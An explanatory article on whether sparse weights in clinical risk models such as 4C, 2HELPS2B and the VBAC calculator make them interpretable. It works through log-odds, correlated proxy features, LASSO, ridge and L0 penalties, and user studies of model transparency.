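# Sparsity as a proxy for interpretability: when near-zero weights help a clinician and when they mislead

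## Clinical risk models, their weights and what sparsity means

A clinical risk model is a formula that turns a patient's measurements into the probability of an outcome, such as a stroke within ten years or death before leaving hospital. Doctors use these models to help decide whom to treat, admit or watch closely. The most common kind multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. A model is sparse when most of its weights are zero or nearly zero. Researchers often report sparsity as if it measured how well people can understand a model, reasoning that a doctor can check eight numbers but not eight hundred.

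The 4C Mortality Score is a typical short model. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, built it from the records of 35,463 patients in British hospitals. It awards points for eight things staff know at admission: age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness, and blood levels of urea and C reactive protein. The total runs from 0 to 21. In a second group of 22,361 patients, about 1% of those with 3 points or fewer died in hospital, compared with 62% of those with 15 or more.

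### Log-odds, weights and the intercept

The inputs of a risk model are called features. Logistic regression, the standard method when the outcome is yes or no, multiplies each feature by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the intercept. The resulting score can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so logistic regression treats the score as the log-odds of the outcome. If the outcome is death, the odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A risk of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10% means odds of 1/9 and log-odds of about −2.2. The risk for a given score is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

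A weight is the change in log-odds for a one-unit increase in the feature, so its size depends on the unit. *Baseline risk factors of in-hospital mortality after surgery*, a study of patients operated on for a tear in the aorta, reports a weight of 0.026 per year of age and 0.153 per unit of lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The lactate weight is about six times larger, but twenty years of age add about as much to the score as 3.3 units of lactate. A reader can't tell from the two weights alone which feature does more to separate one patient from another.

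Standardising the features removes the problem of units. The modeller subtracts the average from each measurement and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients vary around the average. A standardised value of +1 means one standard deviation above average, whether the feature is age or blood pressure. *Admission Leuko-Glycemic Index and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Acute Surgical Abdomen* reports its results in this form, using the logarithm of an index that combines white-cell count and blood glucose. Each increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of death by 1.44. The weight is the natural logarithm of 1.44, about 0.36.

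Standardising also makes the intercept easier to interpret. With features in raw units, the intercept is the predicted log-odds for a patient whose every measurement is zero. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026) points out that such a patient often lies far outside the data. The model in *Predictive scoring systems for in-hospital mortality due to acutely decompensated liver cirrhosis* has an intercept of −9.299. Taken literally, this is the score of a newborn with no infection and with bilirubin and creatinine both at 1 mg/dL, and it corresponds to a risk below one in ten thousand. With standardised features, the intercept is the predicted log-odds for a patient with average values on every feature.

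### An invented model of death in hospital

The example throughout is an invented model, not fitted to data, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It predicts death in hospital from six standardised features and has an intercept of −2.5. Two of the features, urea and creatinine, are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood, so both tend to rise when the kidneys fail.

| Feature | Weight | Odds multiply by (per standard deviation) | One patient's value | Contribution to the score |
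|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 1.82 | +1 | +0.60 |
| Lactate | 0.50 | 1.65 | +2 | +1.00 |
| Urea | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | −0.40 | 0.67 | −1 | +0.40 |
| Sodium | 0.004 | 1.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The patient in the table is older than average, has a high lactate and a low blood pressure, and is average in everything else. The contributions add up to 2.0, and adding the intercept of −2.5 gives a score of −0.5. That score corresponds to a risk of dying in hospital of about 38% (1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38). A patient who is average in everything scores −2.5 and has a risk of 7.6%.

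A weight corresponds to a fixed change in log-odds, but the change in percentage points depends on the patient's starting risk. Increasing urea by one standard deviation adds 0.45 to every patient's score. This raises the risk from 7.6% to 11.4% for the average patient and from 38% to 49% for the patient in the table, so a clinician needs to specify the patient when explaining what a weight means at the bedside.

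The example also needs correlations among its features. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. In the invented model, urea and creatinine correlate at 0.8 and every other pair at 0. The zeros are a simplification, since age and kidney function, for example, are related in real patients. The 0.8 is realistic, as *Prediction of gastrointestinal hemorrhage in cardiology inpatients using an interpretable XGBoost model* found 0.78 for the same two blood tests, and *Serum interleukin-6, procalcitonin, and C-reactive protein at hospital admission* found 0.85 in patients with covid-19.

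### Judging the predictions: AUC

Papers on risk models usually summarise performance with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 4C score had an AUC of 0.77 in its second group of patients.

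Even a correct risk model should not be expected to rank patients perfectly. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people, gave each a risk, and made the event occur with exactly that probability, so the risk score was correct by construction. The AUC was only 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve, but 0.93 when most people had risks near 0 or near 1. The AUC therefore depends heavily on how spread out the risks are in the population. If the invented model's risks were exactly right and its features followed bell curves, about one patient in ten would die and the AUC would be roughly 0.75.

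The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 1 to the intercept of the invented model leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the average patient's risk from 7.6% to 18%. Calibration is a separate property that describes whether stated risks match observed frequencies. Van Dalen regards it as the better basis for judging a tool that gives patients a risk figure.

People who remove features from a model usually check whether its AUC has changed. If it hasn't, the shorter model ranks patients about as well as the longer one did. But an unchanged AUC is poor evidence that the removed features were unrelated to the outcome, because a remaining feature may carry much of the same information.

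### Sparsity, and two ways to depend on a feature

Sparsity is the share of a model's weights that are zero or near zero. *Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2018) sets the cut-off for "near zero" at 1% of the largest absolute weight. The largest weight in the invented model is 0.60, so the cut-off is 0.006. Sodium's weight is 0.004, which is below the cut-off, and creatinine's is exactly zero, so two of the six weights count and the sparsity is 33%.

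Creatinine's zero weight is enough to show that the model's prediction does not depend directly on creatinine. A prediction depends directly on a feature when changing that input alone changes the prediction. If someone edited the patient's record to raise creatinine by three standard deviations and changed nothing else, the score would stay the same.

Patients who differ in one input usually differ in others too. When creatinine is one standard deviation above the mean, urea averages 0.8 standard deviations above its own mean. Urea has a weight of 0.45, so these patients' scores are higher by 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 on average. A second patient might have the same age, lactate and blood pressure as the one in the table, but creatinine two standard deviations above the mean and urea 1.6 above, as the correlation predicts. This patient's score would be 0.22 and the risk 55%, compared with 38% for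 the first patient. This is called indirect dependence, which means that the prediction tracks a variable through correlated features, even if that variable's own weight is zero. Urea is a proxy feature here because it carries information about another variable.

For a difference of one standard deviation, the score moves by 0.40 with blood pressure, 0.36 with creatinine and 0.004 with sodium. Ranking the features by weight would put creatinine last, below sodium, even though the score moves ninety times as much with creatinine. An ordinary check for overlap between features may not detect this problem. *Prediction of gastrointestinal hemorrhage in cardiology inpatients using an interpretable XGBoost model* reported a correlation of 0.78 but concluded that its features did not overlap problematically, because no pair exceeded 0.8.

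The same arithmetic appears in the textbook example that Sidebotham and Jones use, a simulated set of 200 adults. With sex as the only feature, the model predicts that men are 12.7 kg heavier than women. Adding height reduces the coefficient for male sex to 9.8 kg, because a coefficient in such a model is the effect of one feature with all the others held constant, and part of the original difference came from men being taller. The two figures imply that men are on average a little under 7 cm taller. Their model with height alone predicts 0.5 kg for every centimetre, so it still predicts that men are on average more than 3 kg heavier, even though it doesn't include sex as a feature.

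Direct dependence is determined by the formula alone, but indirect dependence is also determined by the patients, so it can change even when the weights don't. For instance, bleeding into the gut raises urea more than creatinine, so among patients with such bleeding the correlation would probably be weaker than 0.8 and the scores would follow creatinine less closely. Measuring a model's indirect dependence on a variable therefore requires patient data as well as the weights.

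Neither kind of dependence implies causation. Lowering a patient's urea by dialysis would lower the score, but a trial would be needed to show whether it would also lower the chance of death.

Real scores have the same gap as the invented one. The hospitals in the 4C study recorded creatinine for 83% of the first group of patients and urea for only 74%, yet the final score includes urea and not creatinine. The GWTG-HF score, which predicts death in hospital from heart failure, also includes urea but not creatinine. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* lists its inputs as age, blood pressure, heart rate, urea nitrogen, sodium, chronic lung disease and race. Creatinine's absence from these scores does not show that it is unrelated to death in such patients. *Admission Leuko-Glycemic Index and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Acute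 Surgical Abdomen* found that an increase of one standard deviation in urea, on a log scale, was associated with 5.27 times the odds of death, and the same increase in creatinine with 4.62 times the odds.

### A property of a list and a property of its reader

Anyone with a list of a model's weights and a cut-off can compute its sparsity. Interpretability concerns what a person can correctly conclude from those weights. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define it as using a model to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data, where relevant means that it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. By that definition, a doctor with one patient and an auditor checking for racial bias may learn different amounts from the same six weights. The question is how far sparsity can stand in for interpretability, which is the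 property people care about.

Much of the literature on linear models, a family based on weighted sums that includes logistic regression, defines interpretability as sparsity, which leaves little room to ask whether one is a good proxy for the other. Wang and colleagues observe that interpretability in these models often simply means sparsity in the weights, and treat it as a prerequisite for their own, more demanding standard. In its experiments, *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) measures sparsity by "model size", which for a linear model is the number of coefficients, and ties that measure to interpretability by definition. More recently, *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a penalty that pushes weights to zero and concludes that the resulting sparsity "yields interpretability in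 terms of which covariates have nonzero coefficients". This is correct in a narrow sense, because the non-zero weights identify the features the prediction directly depends on, but not the variables those features stand in for.

Others are more cautious. Murdoch and colleagues think practitioners can interpret the non-zero weights only if there are few enough of them and small changes to the data don't change which weights are non-zero. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, call sparsity the typical proxy for interpretability but doubt that practitioners always find sparse models easier to interpret.

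Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with only two features, predicting a child's age from height and body weight, which correlate at 0.9 and both rise with age. The best-fitting formula, in standardised units, is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times body weight. The minus sign implies that, of two children of the same height, the heavier is probably the younger. A reader who considers body weight alone will wrongly conclude that heavier children are younger in general. The order in which someone explains the formula matters too. A blank model has an average squared error of 2.04. Adding height first reduces the error to 1.13, and then adding body weight reduces it to 0.25. Adding body weight first raises the error to 4.74, because the formula then predicts that heavier children are younger. The number of non-zero weights is two in either case, so Bertsimas and colleagues proposed a measure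 that also counts the error at each step.

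## Deciding whether a short model helps the clinician or the auditor

The case for sparsity is easiest to judge one use at a time, because the same model can suit one reader and fail another. A nurse adding up points by hand needs few items and easy numbers. An auditor with a spreadsheet and a week for the task can review three hundred weights, as long as someone supplies them.

Ustun, Tracà and Rudin build very short models, but they call sparsity only "a single aspect of interpretability". In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2014), they describe a method for producing scores with small whole-number weights. They want a score to have few terms, weights that people can compare at a glance, and weight signs that agree with what experts already believe. They also distinguish an interpretable model, which is easy to understand, from a practical one, which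 is easy to use.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, argue that more sparsity doesn't always mean more interpretability, partly because people resist explanations that look too simple for the problem. They imagine a physician with about 70 variables who fits a model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets some of them to exactly zero. After rounding, the model has only one feature, but it isn't very accurate and looks unreasonable to the physician. Yet Rudin and colleagues call sparsity necessary where staff have to memorise the model, which they say is common in healthcare and criminal justice.

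Bektaş and Gönen are less guarded in recommending sparsity in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*. They argue that people can follow a model's reasoning more easily when it uses few features. They would also apply sparsity to groups, so that a model keeps or drops all the genes in a biological pathway together and a doctor reads the names of two pathways instead of hundreds of genes. They warn that correlated variables can make one common measure of feature importance misleading in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but they don't warn that correlation causes similar trouble for the weights LASSO leaves in a linear model.

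### Five uses and what they require

| Use | What the reader needs | Do fewer non-zero weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a score without a computer | Few terms and small whole numbers | Yes |
| Collecting fewer measurements | Few inputs to measure or type in | Yes, if the other weights are exactly zero |
| Following one patient's prediction | Visible weights, and few large contributions for that patient | Somewhat |
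| Disputing a term | The weight of that term | Hardly |
| Checking the model line by line | All the weights, and enough time | They save time |

Rudin and colleagues illustrate bedside arithmetic with a screening score for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Patients get 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40, and they lose 6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A woman of 50 with a BMI of 42 and normal blood pressure scores −2. If she developed high blood pressure, she would score 2 and screen positive. If her BMI also fell to 38, she would score 0 and screen negative.

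A doctor can work out the original score while talking to the patient. Rudin and colleagues note that the sums would be much harder with weights such as 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. Both scores have five non-zero weights, so counting them misses most of what makes the original usable.

Both groups of researchers justify short models by citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. This limit matters to someone who has to hold a score in their head. It matters much less to someone reading a printed list, who can take the lines one at a time, and it doesn't apply to a computer that calculates the score from the patient's record.

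A short model can require far fewer measurements. In *Creating parsimonious patient-level prediction models using feature selection*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and Williams predicted dementia over five years in 301,226 Dutch patients aged 55 to 84. LASSO kept 319 features and reached an AUC of 0.868. A method that caps the number of features kept five, and its AUC was 0.005 lower. Age had by far the largest weight in every model, which is why dropping most of the other features lowered the AUC so little.

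All of these features came from records that general practitioners already kept, so the shorter model would not reduce the number of blood tests at a clinic with the same records. The clinic would still have fewer fields to connect to its record system, and a doctor could calculate the five-feature score by hand. Markus and colleagues name connecting fields to record systems and calculating scores by hand as obstacles to using longer models.

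A short model helps most when people type in the values. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 inputs, and Rudin and colleagues point out that typing errors in them have affected its results. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 5% for a form with five.

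A near-zero weight does not reduce this work. Sodium has a weight of 0.004 in the invented model, and while that term stays in the formula, someone has to measure sodium or decide what to enter when it is missing. A designer who wants to avoid the blood test has to set the weight to exactly zero and then check the shortened model's predictions.

To follow one patient's prediction, a clinician needs to see the weights, but the model can be fairly long. Many features are yes-or-no items, and an item the patient doesn't have contributes nothing, so a model with 60 such items may need only four lines to explain a particular patient's prediction. The explanation can't stay that short when many small contributions add up. Fifty terms that each add 0.02 to the score raise it by as much as the high lactate did in the earlier example, and leaving them out would hide a real part of the prediction.

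A longer model mostly just takes an auditor more time to check. At two minutes per weight, the 319 weights of the dementia model would take between ten and eleven hours. That is reasonable before a hospital adopts a model, but impossible during a consultation.

### 2HELPS2B, a learned score for seizures

Many bedside scores are short because a committee chose their features. Ustun and colleagues report that a panel of experts chose the features and weights of APACHE II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care. The designers of CHADS₂, a stroke score, gave two points for a previous stroke and one for each of four other risk factors because a previous stroke raised the risk about as much as two of the others combined. A feature may be missing from such a score only because nobody proposed it.

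An algorithm chose the points for 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Its name is a mnemonic for its six items. Moffet, Subramaniam and colleagues explain in *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* (2020) that most seizures in patients with acute brain injury are invisible from the bedside. Staff can detect these only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Struck, Ustun and colleagues developed the score from a database of 5,427 continuous EEG sessions at three American hospitals (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

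| Part of the name | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges, such as spikes | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of an L pattern | 1 |
| S | A history of seizures | 1 |
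| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator, gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for a score of 0, then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for scores of 1 to 5, and more than 95% for 6 or 7. These figures match a logistic regression with an intercept of −3 and a weight of 1 per point. Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7, so a doctor who remembers that number and that 3 points means even odds can rebuild the table.

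The Hospitalist reported from a neurology conference that the final model had an AUC of 0.821 and a calibration error of 2.7%, meaning that predicted and observed seizure rates differed by 2.7 percentage points on average. Struck and colleagues tested the score on an independent group of patients in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (2020). Doctors use the score to decide how long to keep recording: one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for anything higher.

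A more recent test used short recordings, typically 20 to 30 minutes, because many hospitals can't afford continuous monitoring. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) scored 670 of these recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Excluding 26 recordings that already showed a seizure, 86 were followed by a seizure within 24 hours, and all 86 had scored at least 1. The seizure rate rose from 12% at a score of 1 to 100% at scores of 4 or more, although only five recordings scored that high. The study was retrospective and covered a single hospital, but it suggests that the score can rank patients under conditions its designers hadn't planned for.

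The points are easier to add than to interpret. Brief rhythmic discharges carry the largest weight, two points, but Hsiao and colleagues found them in only 3 of the 670 recordings, whereas 44% involved a history of seizures. Standardising both items on these figures reduces the weight for the discharges to about 0.13 and gives a history of seizures a weight of about 0.50. The discharges are very informative about the few patients who have them, but they do little to separate the rest. The items also depend on one another. A patient can't have "plus" features without an L pattern, so a doctor can't vary that item while holding all the others constant.

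A count of six items is also a poor measure of what it takes to obtain them. Five require an EEG machine and someone trained to read the recording in standard terms. Even so, Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* reports that four more hospitals have adopted the score, and that the university's researchers estimate it would save $54 million a year if every American hospital used it. One of the score's developers works at Duke, so this is not an independent estimate.

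A score that is easy to copy is also easy to use for patients and outcomes it wasn't designed for. QxMD warns against using 2HELPS2B after cardiac arrest or for planned epilepsy monitoring. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* tests the score against recovery of consciousness and death in hospital. The algorithm set the points to predict seizures, so the score needs separate validation for each new outcome.

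### An audit that needed two visible weights

Doctors and pregnant women use risk models to decide whether to attempt a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. Grobman and colleagues published a widely used model in *Development of a Nomogram for Prediction of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (2007). The formula used age, BMI, obstetric history, and two terms for race and ethnicity. It subtracted 0.671 from the log-odds of a successful vaginal birth if the woman was African American and 0.680 if she was Hispanic, so each term roughly halved the odds. For a 30-year-old woman with a BMI of 25, no previous vaginal births, and an earlier caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, the predicted chance was 75% without either term and 60% with one.

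In *Challenging the Use of Race in the Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Section Calculator* (2019), Vyas and colleagues argued that the calculator's race and ethnicity terms had no established biological basis and could steer Black and Hispanic women towards repeat surgery. In 2021 Grobman and colleagues published a replacement without those terms. Its AUC was about 0.75, similar to the original's.

The critics could make their case because anyone could read the two numbers and calculate their effect on a particular woman. The short formula made the terms easier to spot, but the objection would have been just as strong with a hundred other features in the model. Removing the terms ended the model's direct dependence on race and ethnicity, but its predictions could still track them through other features.

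Auditing is much harder when a company keeps its formula secret, as with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of the tool, found that race mattered in the approximation, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race beyond its use of age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider this inference faulty, since a feature can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They add that the tool's real dependence on race remains unclear. Publishing the weights would have settled whether COMPAS used race directly, even if the formula had many of them.

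### What happened when people used short models

So far we have assumed that people who can see a short model will use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

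The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five roughly equal groups, one of which had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the open two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though all the groups would have made smaller errors on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

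The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, whether the model was short or long, so the result isn't evidence against short models in particular. For the less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction.

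A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw any model, and those with visible weights then corrected the errors about as well as the others. In the fourth, all 800 participants had the two-feature model, and some saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with visible weights were again worse at correcting the errors when there was no message, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

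In the first two experiments, however, people with the open eight-feature model were worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in price. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, without having preregistered it, but it appeared in both experiments. It suggests that someone who has to use a model quickly may gain nothing from seeing all its weights if there are many.

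The researchers used the visible weights as an auditor would, to find inputs on which the model would fail. They saw in the formula how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price, and designed test cases around that weight. The same weight may have distracted participants, who were looking at one apartment at a time. A hospital could therefore give auditors the full formula and show the doctor only the prediction, with the weights available on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding the weights by default, asking users for their own estimate first, and flagging unusual cases.

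The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and the researchers warn that experts or medical tasks might give different results. Doctors know far more about their patients than most people know about Manhattan property, and might notice an odd case regardless of how much other information is on the screen. They also work under time pressure, which could make the overload worse. The experiments are a good reason to test a clinical score on the people who will use it, but the result of that test can't be predicted from them.

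In the experiments, participants could recognise three bathrooms as odd largely because the screen also listed the number of bedrooms, which the two-feature model didn't use. In the invented model, creatinine can similarly show that a urea value is odd. A patient with average creatinine should have roughly average urea, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around that value, so urea two standard deviations above the mean would be very unusual and might point to bleeding into the gut. But a form that asks only for features with non-zero weights would leave creatinine out, so neither a doctor nor an automatic alert could notice the mismatch from the form alone.

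### Reviewing the differences from current practice

Clinicians who are considering a new model already have a way of deciding, so they may care less about its full list of weights than about what it would change. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, built a method around this idea. Their models recommend treatments instead of predicting risks. They first fit a logistic regression to past records to estimate how doctors currently choose a treatment. They then search for a better treatment rule, with a penalty for each weight's distance from its value in current practice. If b is a current weight and β the proposed one, the method maximises:

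expected outcome − λ × (sum of |β − b| over all features)

This penalty pulls weights towards values that match what doctors already do, rather than towards zero as ordinary LASSO does. A larger λ leaves fewer weights that differ from current practice. The user sets a minimum acceptable outcome and a target number of changed weights, and the method chooses λ to match. The proposed rule can be sparse in this relative sense even if none of its weights are zero.

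The expected outcome also comes from past records. The method gives a patient's result more weight if the new rule is more likely than the doctors were to choose the treatment that patient received. For example, if doctors had a 50% chance of giving a drug and the new rule has a 75% chance, the result of a patient who got the drug counts 1.5 times.

Weisenthal and colleagues applied the method to about 4,700 intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The decision was whether to give vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, over a 15-minute period, and the outcome was blood pressure at the end of that period. The rule could use nine features, including blood pressure, heart rate, lactate and creatinine. The researchers aimed for a single difference from current practice, and the method changed the weight on blood pressure. The estimated average final pressure was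 57.5 under current practice and 59.9 under the new rule, close to the threshold of 60 for adequate blood flow to the vital organs.

A clinician can review this change in a few minutes and would probably question it. Doctors gave the drugs more readily to patients with lower blood pressure, so the weight on blood pressure was negative. The proposed weight was slightly above zero, so the rule would no longer prioritize the patients with the lowest pressure. Weisenthal and colleagues offer two explanations other than better treatment. First, the records didn't identify why each patient's pressure was low, and patients with infections may have responded differently from patients who were bleeding. Second, the chosen outcome ignored death and the drugs' side effects. They recommend that the medical team review any rule the method produces, and here the team could start with the single changed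 weight.

The method doesn't always pick out the right weight. In 500 simulated data sets with nine features, the weight on the most relevant feature differed from current practice in 97% of the sets. The weight on a less relevant feature, correlated with the first, differed in 27%, and the weight on each of the seven irrelevant features differed in 10 to 12%. Weisenthal and colleagues hypothesize that sparse differences will encourage adoption, but they didn't test this on clinicians.

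Reviewers can apply the same approach when a hospital updates a risk model. Suppose new data lead the hospital to cut urea's weight in the invented model from 0.45 to 0.30 and change nothing else. The reviewer has one changed weight to consider, and creatinine's weight is still zero. But the average rise in the score for each standard deviation of creatinine falls from 0.36 to 0.24, because creatinine is correlated with urea. A list of changed weights would not show this drop.

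## Fitting a sparse model and which correlated feature it keeps

In a real model, a zero weight like creatinine's usually comes from the fitting method. Ordinary logistic regression almost never produces one, because even an irrelevant feature has some chance association with the outcome in any sample. To get zeros, modellers add a penalty, a term in the fitting objective that grows with the size or number of nonzero weights. The form of the penalty determines how weights reach zero. When two features carry nearly the same information, which one keeps its weight may depend on chance.

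### How the LASSO reaches exactly zero

For logistic regression, the LASSO finds the weights that maximise:

log-likelihood − λ × (sum of absolute weights)

The log-likelihood is higher when the predicted risks fit the recorded outcomes better. The modeller picks the penalty strength, λ, and a larger λ generally gives smaller weights and more zeros. Modellers standardise the features first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. Age in decades has a weight ten times as large as age in years, so its penalty would be ten times as large too.

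The arithmetic is simplest for a standardised continuous outcome, such as length of stay in hospital, and standardised features that are uncorrelated with one another. The LASSO can then treat each weight separately. If c is the weight without a penalty, it chooses the weight w that minimises:

½ × (w − c)² + λ × |w|

Suppose three features have unpenalised weights of 0.50, 0.12 and −0.05, and the penalty strength is 0.10. Lowering the first weight from 0.50 by a small step reduces the penalty by 0.10 times the step. It also worsens the fit by roughly the step times the distance the weight has already moved, which is almost nothing at first. The reduction in penalty exceeds the worsening in fit until the weight has moved by 0.10, so the weight stops at 0.40. The second weight moves from 0.12 to 0.02 in the same way.

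The third weight starts only 0.05 from zero, so it reaches zero while the drop in the penalty still outweighs the worsening of the fit. Moving past zero would worsen the fit further and increase the penalty again, so the weight stays at exactly zero.

Logistic regression has no such one-step formula, so software adjusts the weights repeatedly until they settle. But a similar comparison determines which weights are zero. Okyere and Nyanney (2026), in *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, explain that a weight is exactly zero when the feature would improve the fit too little relative to the penalty strength. This improvement is what the feature would add to the features already in the model. A zero from the LASSO therefore doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, since a strongly related feature can still add very little to the others.

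By design, the LASSO penalty also makes the surviving weights smaller than they would be without it. In a logistic regression, shrinking the first feature's weight from 0.50 to 0.40 would lower its odds multiplier from 1.65 to 1.49. This shrinkage often improves predictions for new patients, because unpenalised weights tend to be too extreme in small samples. But an auditor who uses the shrunken weight to judge how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome will underestimate the association.

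### Ridge regression and limits on the number of weights

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example, adding 0.10 times the squared weight divides each unpenalised weight by 1.2. None of the weights becomes zero, because the penalty falls more slowly as a weight approaches zero. At a weight of 0.01, the ridge penalty falls by only 0.002 per unit decrease in the weight, whereas the LASSO penalty would still fall by 0.10.

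A third kind of penalty adds a fixed amount for every non-zero weight, whatever its size. Statisticians call this an L0 penalty, and they call the LASSO's penalty L1 and ridge's L2. With an L0 penalty of 0.005 per feature, the model in the example keeps a feature if half its squared weight exceeds 0.005, so the weight must be above 0.10 in absolute value. Features above that threshold keep their full weight.

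| Weight without a penalty | LASSO | Ridge | Fixed charge per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

A fixed penalty per feature most directly matches what people usually mean by a short model, but it is much harder to apply when features are correlated. The value of one feature then depends on which others are in the model, so the modeller has to compare combinations, and there are about ten billion ways to choose 10 features from 50.

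*Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data* (Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues, 2024) used two approximations that avoid this search. Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly improves the weights and sets all but the largest to zero, and the modeller can specify the maximum number of features. Broken adaptive ridge fits a ridge regression many times, each time penalising a weight more heavily if it was small in the previous round. Small weights shrink to zero and each large weight adds about the same penalty regardless of its size, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of features kept.

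Modellers who want a bedside score can go further and require whole-number weights. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin developed a method that penalises each feature used, restricts the weights to a list of whole numbers, and searches for the best combination using integer programming. This kind of search can rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one, though it can still take a long time.

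Rounding a fitted model's weights to whole numbers is quicker than searching for the best whole-number weights, but it can give a much worse score. Three weights of 0.45 would all round to zero, even though together they can add 1.35 to a patient's score. A search can give one of the three features a full point to make up for the other two. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, an imaginary physician loses features in a similar way, rounding a LASSO model and ending up with only one.

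### Two features with nearly the same information

Suppose a data set contains creatinine twice, once in milligrams per decilitre and once in micromoles per litre. After standardisation the two columns are identical. If the best total weight is 0.30, the LASSO can put all of it on the first column, all of it on the second, or 0.10 on one and 0.20 on the other. The predictions are the same in each case, and so is the penalty, because the absolute weights add up to 0.30. A split with opposite signs, such as 0.40 and −0.10, gives the same predictions but has a larger penalty, because the absolute weights add up to 0.50.

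The data therefore give no reason to prefer one of these splits over another. Common software updates one weight at a time, starting from zero, so the first column in the file may get the whole weight. Ridge regression favours an equal split, because the sum of squares is 0.045 when the columns share the weight equally and 0.09 when one column has all of it. An L0 penalty favours using only one column, but the penalty is the same whichever column is used.

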